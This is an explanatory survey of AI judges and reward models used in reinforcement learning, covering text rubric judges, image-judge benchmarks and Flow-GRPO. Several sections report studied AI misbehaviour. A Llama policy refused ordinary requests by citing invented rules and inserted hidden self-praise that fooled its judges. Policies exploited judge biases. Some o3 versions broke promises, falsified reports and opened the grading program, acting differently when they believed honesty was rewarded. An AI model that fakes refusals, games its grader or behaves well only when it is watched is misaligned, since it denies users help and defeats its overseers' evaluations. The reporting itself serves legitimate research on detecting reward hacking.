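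The Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and cited a rule it had made up. It then added text praising the refusal, laid out so that a judge might not recognize it as part of the response. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

The gold-standard judge accepted the invented rule and gave a 9 to the refusal to write the essay. Its instructions already warned about manipulative outputs, because the researchers had seen some in earlier trials. The judge still failed to detect this trick after they rewrote the instructions to describe it.

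The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the Arena-Hard judge, which had played no part in the training. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and behind only OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% in the published comparison. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 39.1%. The two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

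Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test with judges that compare two responses instead of scoring one. Each response's reward was the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. A Llama policy trained this way scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Among other tricks, this policy added requirements, presented them as the user's, and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real, which put the competing response at a disadvantage.

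### Agreement did not predict the outcome

The researchers tried several changes to the judges. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on the fixed test, and whether the gold-standard judge gave the resulting policies high or low scores at the end of training.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Final gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
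| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | low |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | high, through deception |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | high |

The judge that agreed most with the gold-standard judge used rubrics the gold-standard judge had written for every prompt, yet the policies trained with it ended with low scores. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite training outcomes. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking by policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

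Policies' gold-standard scores depended on whether the judge used to train them had imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and on how long that reasoning was. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, led to lower scores. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that detailed supervision makes a judge more effective. A less encouraging explanation, which also accounts for the deception, is that the imitating judges probably picked up the gold-standard judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. A policy that learns to fool the imitator then fools the original as well. A judge trained only on scores has different blind spots, so the gold-standard judge can catch a policy that exploits them.

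The reasoning judges weren't clearly better in any way that would matter to a user. Training with either kind of judge led to reward hacking, and the gold-standard judge detected it in only one of the two cases.

The fixed test couldn't reveal any of this because it contained ordinary model responses. A flaw that affects one response in 100,000 would almost certainly not appear among 738 examples. But a policy writes more than a million responses over 1,200 steps, enough to come across the flaw and learn to repeat it.

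Facebook Research trained three versions of a 32-billion-parameter judge with the same method, one on responses from the policy it would score and the others on responses from different models. All three became more accurate on tests with the kind of responses they were trained on, but only the first improved the policy. Training on the policy's own responses probably helps because they contain the kinds of mistakes the judge will have to score. If those responses all come from the start of the policy's training, though, they won't include tricks it learns later.

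### When rubric scores and quality diverge

Meta's experiment mostly used plain scores, but a May 2026 study from Scale AI, the company behind Rubrics as Rewards, examined what goes wrong when the judge marks separate criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. They compared GPT-4o-mini, the judge Gunjal and colleagues had used for Rubrics as Rewards, with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the marks but had no influence on training.

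At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint. They calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if there were 100 equally weighted criteria and all three members rejected the same 39, the rate would be 39%.

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly marked only about 10% of all medical criteria as met. The rate is higher than that partly because it counts only new credits, but its rise means that a growing share of the policy's new credit was unearned. With gpt-oss-120b as judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science.

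HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They accepted responses that met only some of a criterion's requirements, gave credit for claims that a response only implied, and accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions.

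#### A rubric that leaves things out

Even with a better judge, training did not improve responses by every measure. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge over the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but when it judged the responses without rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

On a seven-point scale, training made the responses 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something and only 8.6% to criteria that require a claim to be true or something to be absent. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every false or irrelevant thing it might add.

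The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. The panel also consisted entirely of AI models. Still, AI judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is more convincing than the opposite result would have been.

Overall quality without rubrics fell less with the stronger judge. It dropped by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

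#### Knowing when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They generated responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability the policy assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them.

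With GPT-4o-mini as judge, they stopped converging midway through training, at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving. In all four main runs, the signal and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. Stopping training when the signal peaks avoids the worst over-optimization but can't make up for criteria the rubric leaves out.

### Choosing and combining judges

In *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues at Berkeley trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the Rubrics as Rewards data with five different judges. They kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the judge. On the English part of HealthBench, the trained models scored from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.257 before training. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, they scored from 0.345 to 0.406.

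GPT-4o-mini therefore came first, ahead of gpt-oss-120b at 0.322, although Scale AI had found GPT-4o-mini much less accurate. The two studies used different policies and different ways of turning a rubric into a score, so they don't directly contradict each other. GPT-4o-mini also graded the Berkeley team's HealthBench results, which could have favoured the policy trained with its scores. However, the rankings stayed similar when a model from another company regraded the responses.

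Averaging the scores of two judges didn't help. A policy trained on the average of Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 scored by policies trained with each judge alone.

Ignoring responses on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better. The researchers replaced the reward for each such response with the average of the others in its group, so the response had an advantage of zero under GRPO and the policy learned nothing from it. For example, if four responses have average scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the judges strongly disagree about the first, its reward becomes 0.4, the mean of the other three. This method raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347 while affecting only about 5% of responses.

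The best result, 0.364, came from pairing DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, dropping disputed responses, and giving more weight to whichever judge was more certain. Weighting by certainty without dropping disputed responses gave 0.330, lower than either judge alone.

These gains may be fragile. On a smaller test set, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 when the researchers dropped no responses, 0.273 when they dropped 2%, and 0.330 when they dropped about 5%. There is no obvious reason for the score to fall and then rise, and the published error margins for HealthBench cover only the choice of test questions, not differences between training runs. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers did repeat the training, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, which is not a statistically significant difference. Dropping disputed responses also can't help when the same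 trick earns undeserved high scores from both judges, as happened with gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 in Meta's experiment.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues had clearer success in limiting response length. After the policy was trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores, 42.9% of its responses reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 4.2% for the original model. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward cut this to 0.2%, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314 on the smaller test set.

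### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In ordinary training, no one knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a policy begins to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately built biases into the reward. One judge scored each response normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a certain feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout or praise for itself. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the two parts separately.

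The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the feature tended to appear in good responses early in training, because rewarding those responses also made the feature more common. Self-praise took the longest to learn but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the original model. Arena-Hard scores often barely changed when a policy was exploiting the bias, which is another reason not to rely on a benchmark with an AI judge.

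The researchers also built an AI agent that reads the training records and estimates when hacking began, without knowing about the planted bias. The best version was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six. The agent can only detect hacking, so a developer still has to repair the reward. The researchers tested it only on runs with a single planted bias.

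### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

A policy can exploit a judge without modelling the judge at all. A more capable model might instead infer what its grader rewards and aim for that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, presents evidence that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking. It was published in July 2026 by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

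Reward-seeking is hard to detect because pleasing a grader and helping a user usually call for the same behavior. To separate the two, the researchers gave models false beliefs about what graders and users prefer. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which stated that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that stated the opposite. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader. Stating the preferences in a prompt works less well because a capable model may recognize the test and choose the answer that looks good.

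The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning aimed only at improving its capabilities. These versions had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

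In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under a grader that rewards honesty would have thought that training had improved it. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the difference in behavior between the two conditions was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

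The trend was strong on short Python problems and on the coding tasks with a promise, but weaker and mixed on two other sets, and the researchers don't know why. They also followed only one model's training run, but a separate comparison supports the trend. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack followed the grader's coding preferences by a margin of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the margin rose from 2 points to 15.

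If this tendency is general, a judge that rarely makes mistakes is easier to exploit than its low error rate suggests. Meta's Llama policy needed hundreds of steps of trial and error before its scores rose sharply. A model that reasons about its grader could look for weaknesses directly, and some versions of o3 did. Højmark and colleagues found that these versions searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

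## Multimodal RewardBench 2: how well AI judges agree with people about images

Developers who train image generators by reinforcement learning mostly score the images with reward models or with vision-language models acting as judges. Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test that Meta researchers released in December 2025 and revised in January 2026, measures how often these scorers choose the same output as people. The best judge agreed with people about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

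### Why a picture has no answer key

Many different pictures can be good responses to the same prompt. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, give the example of a request for a country road in an Impressionist style. A generator could add a woman or some flowers, and neither would be a mistake, so comparing the result with a reference picture would be useless. A verifier could still be possible, since tests can check computer programs, which also have no single right version, but it is hard to find an equivalent test for pictures.

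A picture file is a grid of colour values. If the prompt asks for a red mug to the left of a laptop, a program can read every pixel's colour, but no simple rule identifies which pixels belong to a mug. The program needs a neural network that recognizes objects, and such networks make mistakes. Object detectors and text readers are accurate enough to check images for some prompts, but it is much harder to check whether a hand looks natural or a shadow falls the right way. By contrast, a verifier for a maths problem can read "77" straight from the response.

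People also differ in taste. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compared beauty ratings from people and AI models. A typical person's ratings were closest to the human average, a little further from the AI average, and furthest from another individual's ratings. An AI judge can therefore match average taste closely and still mispredict what the person who asked for the picture will like.

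Some of this variation is predictable. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), an AI system interviewed people about their preferences, then predicted their ratings better than any other predictor in the study, including humans. But a reward usually has to serve all users at once. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that training on fixed pairs of better and worse outputs can't capture personal preferences. They built a benchmark and reward models that allow for free-form preferences.

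Taste can depend on things outside the picture. Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a public test in which 11,123 people guessed whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human and named a favourite. For every picture, people who chose it as their favourite were more likely than others to believe that a human had made it. The survey can't establish whether the belief caused the liking or the other way round.

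Finally, an optimizer has many ways to change an image. A square image 1,024 pixels wide has about 3.1 million colour values, and a generator can shift any of them slightly. These shifts can be almost invisible and still affect a neural network, whereas text changes only by whole tokens, which a reader can usually notice. When Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev against either of two reward models, the reward kept rising while the actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with text, so the result shows that image reward models share this weakness, but not that images are easier to exploit.

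### Does prose have the same problems?

Much of this also applies to writing. There are many good ways to write a short poem, readers have different tastes, and Meta's experiment showed how badly a policy can mislead a judge of essays. Chen also reanalysed an experiment on AI-generated poems and found the same link between liking a work and believing a human made it.

People also don't clearly disagree more about pictures than about text. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), three people compared each of 160 pairs of pictures. All three agreed on 73.8% of the pairs, and only two pairs had no majority. Two randomly chosen annotators would therefore have agreed about 82% of the time, compared with about 73% for InstructGPT's labellers. The pictures illustrated ideas from different language models, which may have made the differences between them unusually clear.

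The bigger difference is in perception. Taste is a problem for judges of both prose and pictures, but a judge of pictures can also be wrong about what the picture shows. A judge of an essay receives every word exactly as the policy wrote it, while a judge of a picture works from a network's encoding of the image, which may have lost an extra finger or a misspelt sign. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) cites evidence that vision-language models also make little use of what the encoding does contain. In one experiment, removing half of the image information after the network's second layer barely changed performance. The paper also reports that judges of images lag behind judges of text.

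### How Meta built the test

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, collected 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks:

- **Text-to-image:** making a picture from a written prompt.
- **Image editing:** changing one or more existing pictures as instructed.
- **Interleaved generation:** producing text and pictures together, as in an illustrated story.
- **Multimodal reasoning:** solving a visual problem, in words alone or with the help of sketches.

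The responses came from 23 models and agents, including GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. For the first three tasks, the researchers began by removing easy pairs. Nine AI judges compared each pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts, and the researchers discarded the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or 18) agreed. Judges therefore probably score lower on the benchmark than they would on an unfiltered set.

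Three professional annotators then compared each remaining pair without knowing which models had produced it. They rated their overall preference on a seven-point scale, and the majority choice became the label.

Multimodal reasoning questions have correct answers, so the preferred responses were chosen differently. Three annotators separately checked the reasoning in each response. The preferred response had a correct answer and reasoning that all three accepted, while the rejected one had a wrong answer or reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed.

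The benchmark also shows each pair to the judge in both orders and counts the two verdicts separately. A judge that always picks the first response is right once and wrong once on each pair, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

### What the judges scored

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label. The last three rows are older automatic scorers that Hu and colleagues tested on text-to-image pairs. CLIPScore measures how similar a picture is to its prompt, VQAScore uses a vision-language model to estimate whether the two match, and ImageReward is a reward model trained on human comparisons.

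| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| VQAScore | 58.3 | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | 54.0 | – | – | – |
| CLIPScore | 51.0 | – | – | – |

Guessing gets 50%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. A judge could match Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% by recognizing the better picture in about 49% of pairs and guessing on the rest. To match ImageReward's 54.0%, it would need to recognize the better picture in only 8% of pairs. GPT-4o, which many image benchmarks had used as their evaluator, scored close to 50% on reasoning.

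Gemini 3 Pro's lead may be slightly inflated, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine judges used to filter the pairs and Gemini 3 Pro was not. A pair that only GPT-5 misjudged, in both orders, stayed in the test because 16 of the 18 votes, or 89%, were correct. But the filter removed any pair that all nine judges got right, even if Gemini 3 Pro would have misjudged it. Hu and colleagues argue that the variety of judges and the high threshold keep such bias small, but they don't measure it.

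The older reward models probably did badly because they learned from pictures made by much weaker generators. Training on human preferences did help. UnifiedReward, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 59.8% on text-to-image pairs, compared with 50.4% for the original model. It still trailed larger general-purpose models that were only given instructions.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of request. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 84.6% of the time on edits that wrote a lot of text into the picture, but only 68.5% of the time on edits that combined several pictures. Everyone can recognize misspelt text, but people judging a combined picture have to weigh several things at once.

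### The human figure of over 90%

Hu and colleagues contrast these scores with agreement of over 90% among people. On the three generative tasks, annotators agreed 95.6% of the time, not counting ties. But that figure covers only the pairs left after the researchers removed those on which people disagreed.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 started with about 5,900 pairs and kept 3,000. It dropped a pair if the annotators' ratings were more than four points apart, if the average rating was too close to neutral, or if the majority vote was a tie. This makes sense because a judge shouldn't lose points on a pair with no clear winner. But the filtering itself also makes agreement among annotators high on the remaining pairs. If they had agreed only half the time on the dropped pairs, their agreement over the whole set would have been about 73%.

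Even on the pairs that remain, a new annotator would probably agree with the original three less often than they agreed with each other. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more popular picture in every pair, and researchers keep only pairs on which three annotators all agree. Those three agree on 100% of the remaining pairs, but sometimes they will all have chosen the less popular picture by chance. A fourth person would match their choice only 67% of the time. The real pairs were surely less contested than this, but Hu and colleagues don't report how often new annotators match the labels, which would be the fair comparison with an AI judge.

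A later study shows how much this kind of filtering can change scores. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three experts relabel an older set of image comparisons, GenAI-Bench, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. With no change to the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and that of PickScore, a small reward model, rose from 70.0% to 79.2%. Some of the removed pairs had mismatched images or wrong labels, so the increase isn't purely due to removing differences in taste.

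The ranking was also different on the older set, where PickScore beat GPT-5.4 by 70.0% to 64.2% before the filtering. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, GPT-5.4 led by 67.5% to 57.6%. A judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on which pictures it compares.

### Harder pairs and repeated mistakes

Judges were less accurate when both outputs came from the same model, as they do in reinforcement learning:

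| Judge, text-to-image | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1 | 71.0 |

Two pictures from one model tend to have the same style and weaknesses, so the judge has to notice finer differences. If a judge's mistakes were random, asking it several times and taking the majority verdict would remove many of them. When Hu and colleagues tried this with up to nine verdicts per pair, GPT and Gemini models improved by only about one percentage point and Qwen3-VL models not at all. That suggests each judge mostly repeats its own mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit.

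One such mistake appeared in the reasoning task, where some pairs compared a response containing pictures with a text-only one. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better response contained pictures, but only 38.9% when it was text-only. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9 points. A policy trained on GPT-5's verdicts could raise its reward by adding pictures to wrong answers.

Judges can also make the opposite error and neglect the picture. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links judges' reliance on text to a tendency to overvalue informative answers. In *Omni-RewardBench*, Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on text, images and audio. They found that judges misperceived the material, let one type of input dominate, or failed to combine information across types.

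#### Changing the question but not the picture

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, looked for biases by changing things that shouldn't affect a verdict. They tested five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,196 edited images, with and without 13 kinds of cue. They also repeated some questions unchanged, because a judge's answers to the same question vary.

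Swapping the order of two edits reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5's verdicts, while asking the same question again reversed 10.5%. An invented claim that most people preferred one of the edits made every judge more likely to choose that edit. Agreement with people rose when the claim favoured the edit they had chosen, and fell for all five judges when it favoured the edit they had rejected.

A small sticker covering at most 4% of the picture also changed the scores. GPT-5.5's rating for preserving detail changed by about 2 points out of 10 on average, compared with 0.9 when the question was repeated without a sticker. This is weaker evidence of bias because a sticker nobody asked for is arguably a failure to preserve the rest of the picture, even though Huang and colleagues checked that the stickers left the requested edit intact. Changing the order of the edits or citing an invented majority doesn't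 alter the pictures, so a changed verdict in those tests is a mistake.

Kimi K2.5 ranked first for agreement with people but third for giving the same verdict when the order changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most consistent when the order changed, but its scores shifted the most when the researchers added cues.

### Newer judges and judges trained for the job

General-purpose models released after the benchmark have not clearly improved on Gemini 3 Pro. The table combines the benchmark's scores with results from Kan and colleagues and from Kumar and colleagues, who each trained their own judges.

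| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| MJ1, 30 billion parameters | 80.2 | 78.1 |

GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5 had, although the studies may have worded their instructions differently. Kan and colleagues also list Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same scores as Gemini 3 Pro, so they may have carried over the older figures.

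The two trained judges show that training matters more than size. MJ1, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, averaged 77.0% over all four tasks, compared with 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. It describes each picture, lists the claims in each response, checks them against its descriptions, and then gives scores. The order matters because models attend less to a picture as their own text gets longer. On 500 editing pairs, instructing the untrained model to work this way raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2%.

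During training, MJ1 earned a reward for choosing the right response and, like Meta's J1, another for consistency. To test consistency, the researchers swapped the two responses, along with every reference to them in the judge's notes, and had the judge write a new verdict. It earned the consistency reward only if it still preferred the same response after the swap. Before they added this reward, the judge picked the first response about twice as often as the second.

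RubricRM writes a weighted rubric for each request before scoring the two pictures. For its training examples, Kan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the pictures and the human choice, and had it write a rubric and scores that led to that choice. Such a rubric may justify the choice without giving the person's actual reasons. Most of the improvement still came from imitating these examples. On editing, imitation raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 64.4% to 73.8%, and reinforcement learning then added 1.6 points.

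Training helps less where the labels depend on preference. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained one judge on six sets of human labels. Its score for recognizing unnatural-looking pictures rose from 68.0 to 81.6, but its score on ImageReward's preference labels rose only from 55.1 to 65.0. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, multiplied by 100.

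#### Scoring one picture at a time

Most of these results come from judges that compare two pictures side by side. In reinforcement learning, scoring each picture separately often takes less computation, but judges then miss small differences. In *VIEScore2* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra scored the pictures from Multimodal RewardBench 2 one at a time. It gave both pictures the same score in 285 of the 1,000 text-to-image pairs, and its accuracy was 61.4%. *R²LR* (2026) found the same problem with edited images. Qwen3-VL-32B often repeated a standard set of scores and correctly ordered only 24.3% of the pairs that people had rated differently.

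Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained a 9-billion-parameter judge to write criteria for each picture and then score that picture on its own. They first used a reward based on the Bradley–Terry rule, which always increases as the gap between the better and worse pictures' scores widens, and the judge learned to push its scores towards the extremes. They then switched to a reward that stops growing once the gap is wide enough. The final judge reached 67.9% on the benchmark's text-to-image pairs, not counting ties, and 58.2% on editing.

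### Does a more accurate judge produce better pictures?

Hu and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark predict how useful a judge is. For each prompt, a model produced eight responses, and a judge picked one through a knockout tournament. Judges with higher benchmark scores tended to pick better responses, with a correlation above 0.8 on every task. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image generator FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on a test of how well pictures match their prompts.

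Picking the best of eight is very mild optimization, though. It moves the outputs by a KL divergence of only about 1.2, according to the formula for best-of-n sampling, and over-optimization usually appears at much larger divergences. The test shows that an accurate judge is good at choosing among ordinary pictures, but not that it would stay reliable if a policy were trained to maximize its scores.

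Bai and colleagues compared their judge with EditScore, a judge eight times as large. On Multimodal RewardBench 2's editing pairs, their judge agreed with people 58.2% of the time and EditScore 53.3%. They then trained the image editor SenseNova-U1.5 with each judge under identical settings. Its score on the editing benchmark ImgEdit rose from 4.30 to 4.52 with their judge and to 4.51 with EditScore. The smaller judge took less compute to run, but its higher agreement with people made almost no difference to the editor's score.

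## Flow-GRPO: training image models on what a program can check

AI judges are unreliable at choosing the better of two pictures, but a program using an object detector or text reader can check whether a picture meets narrow requirements in its prompt, such as three cups or a sign with a certain word on it. Flow-GRPO, a method from 2025, used rewards of this kind to train Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, rose from 63% to 95%, and its score for writing requested text rose from 59% to 92%. Researchers have since published more than 200 papers in this line of work, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026).

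### How noise becomes a picture

Diffusion and flow models start from random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. To train a flow model, developers mix real pictures with noise:

**mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise**

Here t is the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The network receives the mixture, t and a caption, and learns to predict the velocity, which is the noise minus the picture. For example, if a pixel's value is 0.8 and its noise is −0.4, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. Following the velocity backwards from t = 0.5 to t = 0 adds 0.6 and restores the original 0.8.

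To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the network's predictions back to t = 0. At the start, many different pictures would fit the prompt, so the network can only predict a blurry average of them. Its predictions become more specific as the picture takes shape, so the model needs many steps instead of one large jump.

A flow model usually runs deterministically, so the prompt and the starting noise completely determine the picture. Reinforcement learning needs a policy that can take different actions from the same state, so that training can make the better ones more probable. Different starting noise produces different pictures, but the network has no influence over that noise, and each step after it has only one possible outcome. Language models don't have this problem because they sample every token.

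### DDPO, the earlier route

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a sampler that adds a little random noise at every step. The probability of a finished picture is hard to calculate because countless sequences of steps could lead to it, so their method, DDPO, treats each of the 50 steps as a separate decision. The network gives the average next version of the picture and the sampler draws from a bell curve around it, which makes the probability of each step easy to calculate. DDPO makes every step more probable if the sequence ended in a picture with a high reward.

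One reward was the size of the picture's JPEG file, which a program can measure exactly. When smaller files earned more, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. When larger files earned more, it eventually produced pure noise, which JPEG compresses badly. The program measured file size correctly both times, but the reward didn't depend on whether the picture showed anything.

Another reward used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe each picture, and a program measured how similar the description was to the prompt. The original image model never managed to draw a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing. The model improved at it because it also trained on other animals and activities. But text in the picture could fool LLaVA. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the image model learned to write something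 like the number in the picture, and in one case put "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

Black and colleagues used no KL penalty. For their example pictures, they looked through each model's saved versions and chose the last one before the results deteriorated.

### Adding randomness to a flow model

Flow-GRPO makes a flow model's steps random in a way that should not change the overall range of pictures it produces. Each step adds fresh noise and removes a little more of the old noise to compensate. In the form given by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, a step that reduces t by a small amount h is equivalent to:

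**new mixture = mixture − h × velocity − h × σ²/(2t) × estimated noise + σ√h × fresh noise**

The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step, and σ controls how much randomness the sampler adds. The estimated noise is the mixture plus (1 − t) times the velocity. For the pixel above, that is 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.4, the noise that went into the mixture.

To see how the terms balance, suppose a pixel is always 0 in finished pictures. At t = 0.5 its value has a standard deviation of 0.5, which an ordinary step with h = 0.01 reduces to 0.49. With σ at 0.5, adding fresh noise without the correction would give 0.4925. The correction brings this down to 0.4901, and the remaining difference from 0.49 shrinks as the steps get smaller. If the network's predictions are accurate, the partly finished pictures have almost the same distribution at every stage as with ordinary steps, although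 each picture takes a different path.

GRPO then works much as it does for text. Each finished picture's advantage applies to every step that produced it. To save computation, Flow-GRPO uses fewer steps per picture during training than the model uses afterward.

Giving every step the same advantage is crude, because early steps settle the layout and late ones refine details. Liu, He and Li describe several attempts to improve on it. DenseGRPO predicts the finished picture after each step and measures how much the predicted score has changed. TreeGRPO splits one partly finished picture into several branches and finishes each separately. The branches share the same beginning, so any difference in reward must come from the steps after the split. This branching made training 2.4 times faster.

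Dividing by the group's standard deviation is also risky because image scorers' ratings of similar pictures may differ only by noise, which the division can amplify. Sun and colleagues drop that division and raise each reward's difference from the group average to a power greater than one. With a power of two, a difference one-tenth as large gives an advantage one-hundredth as large. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1 Dev using a human-preference score and a measure of similarity to the prompt as rewards, its GenEval score ended at 0.54 with the usual division and 0.67 with their method.

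### GenEval: checking objects with a detector

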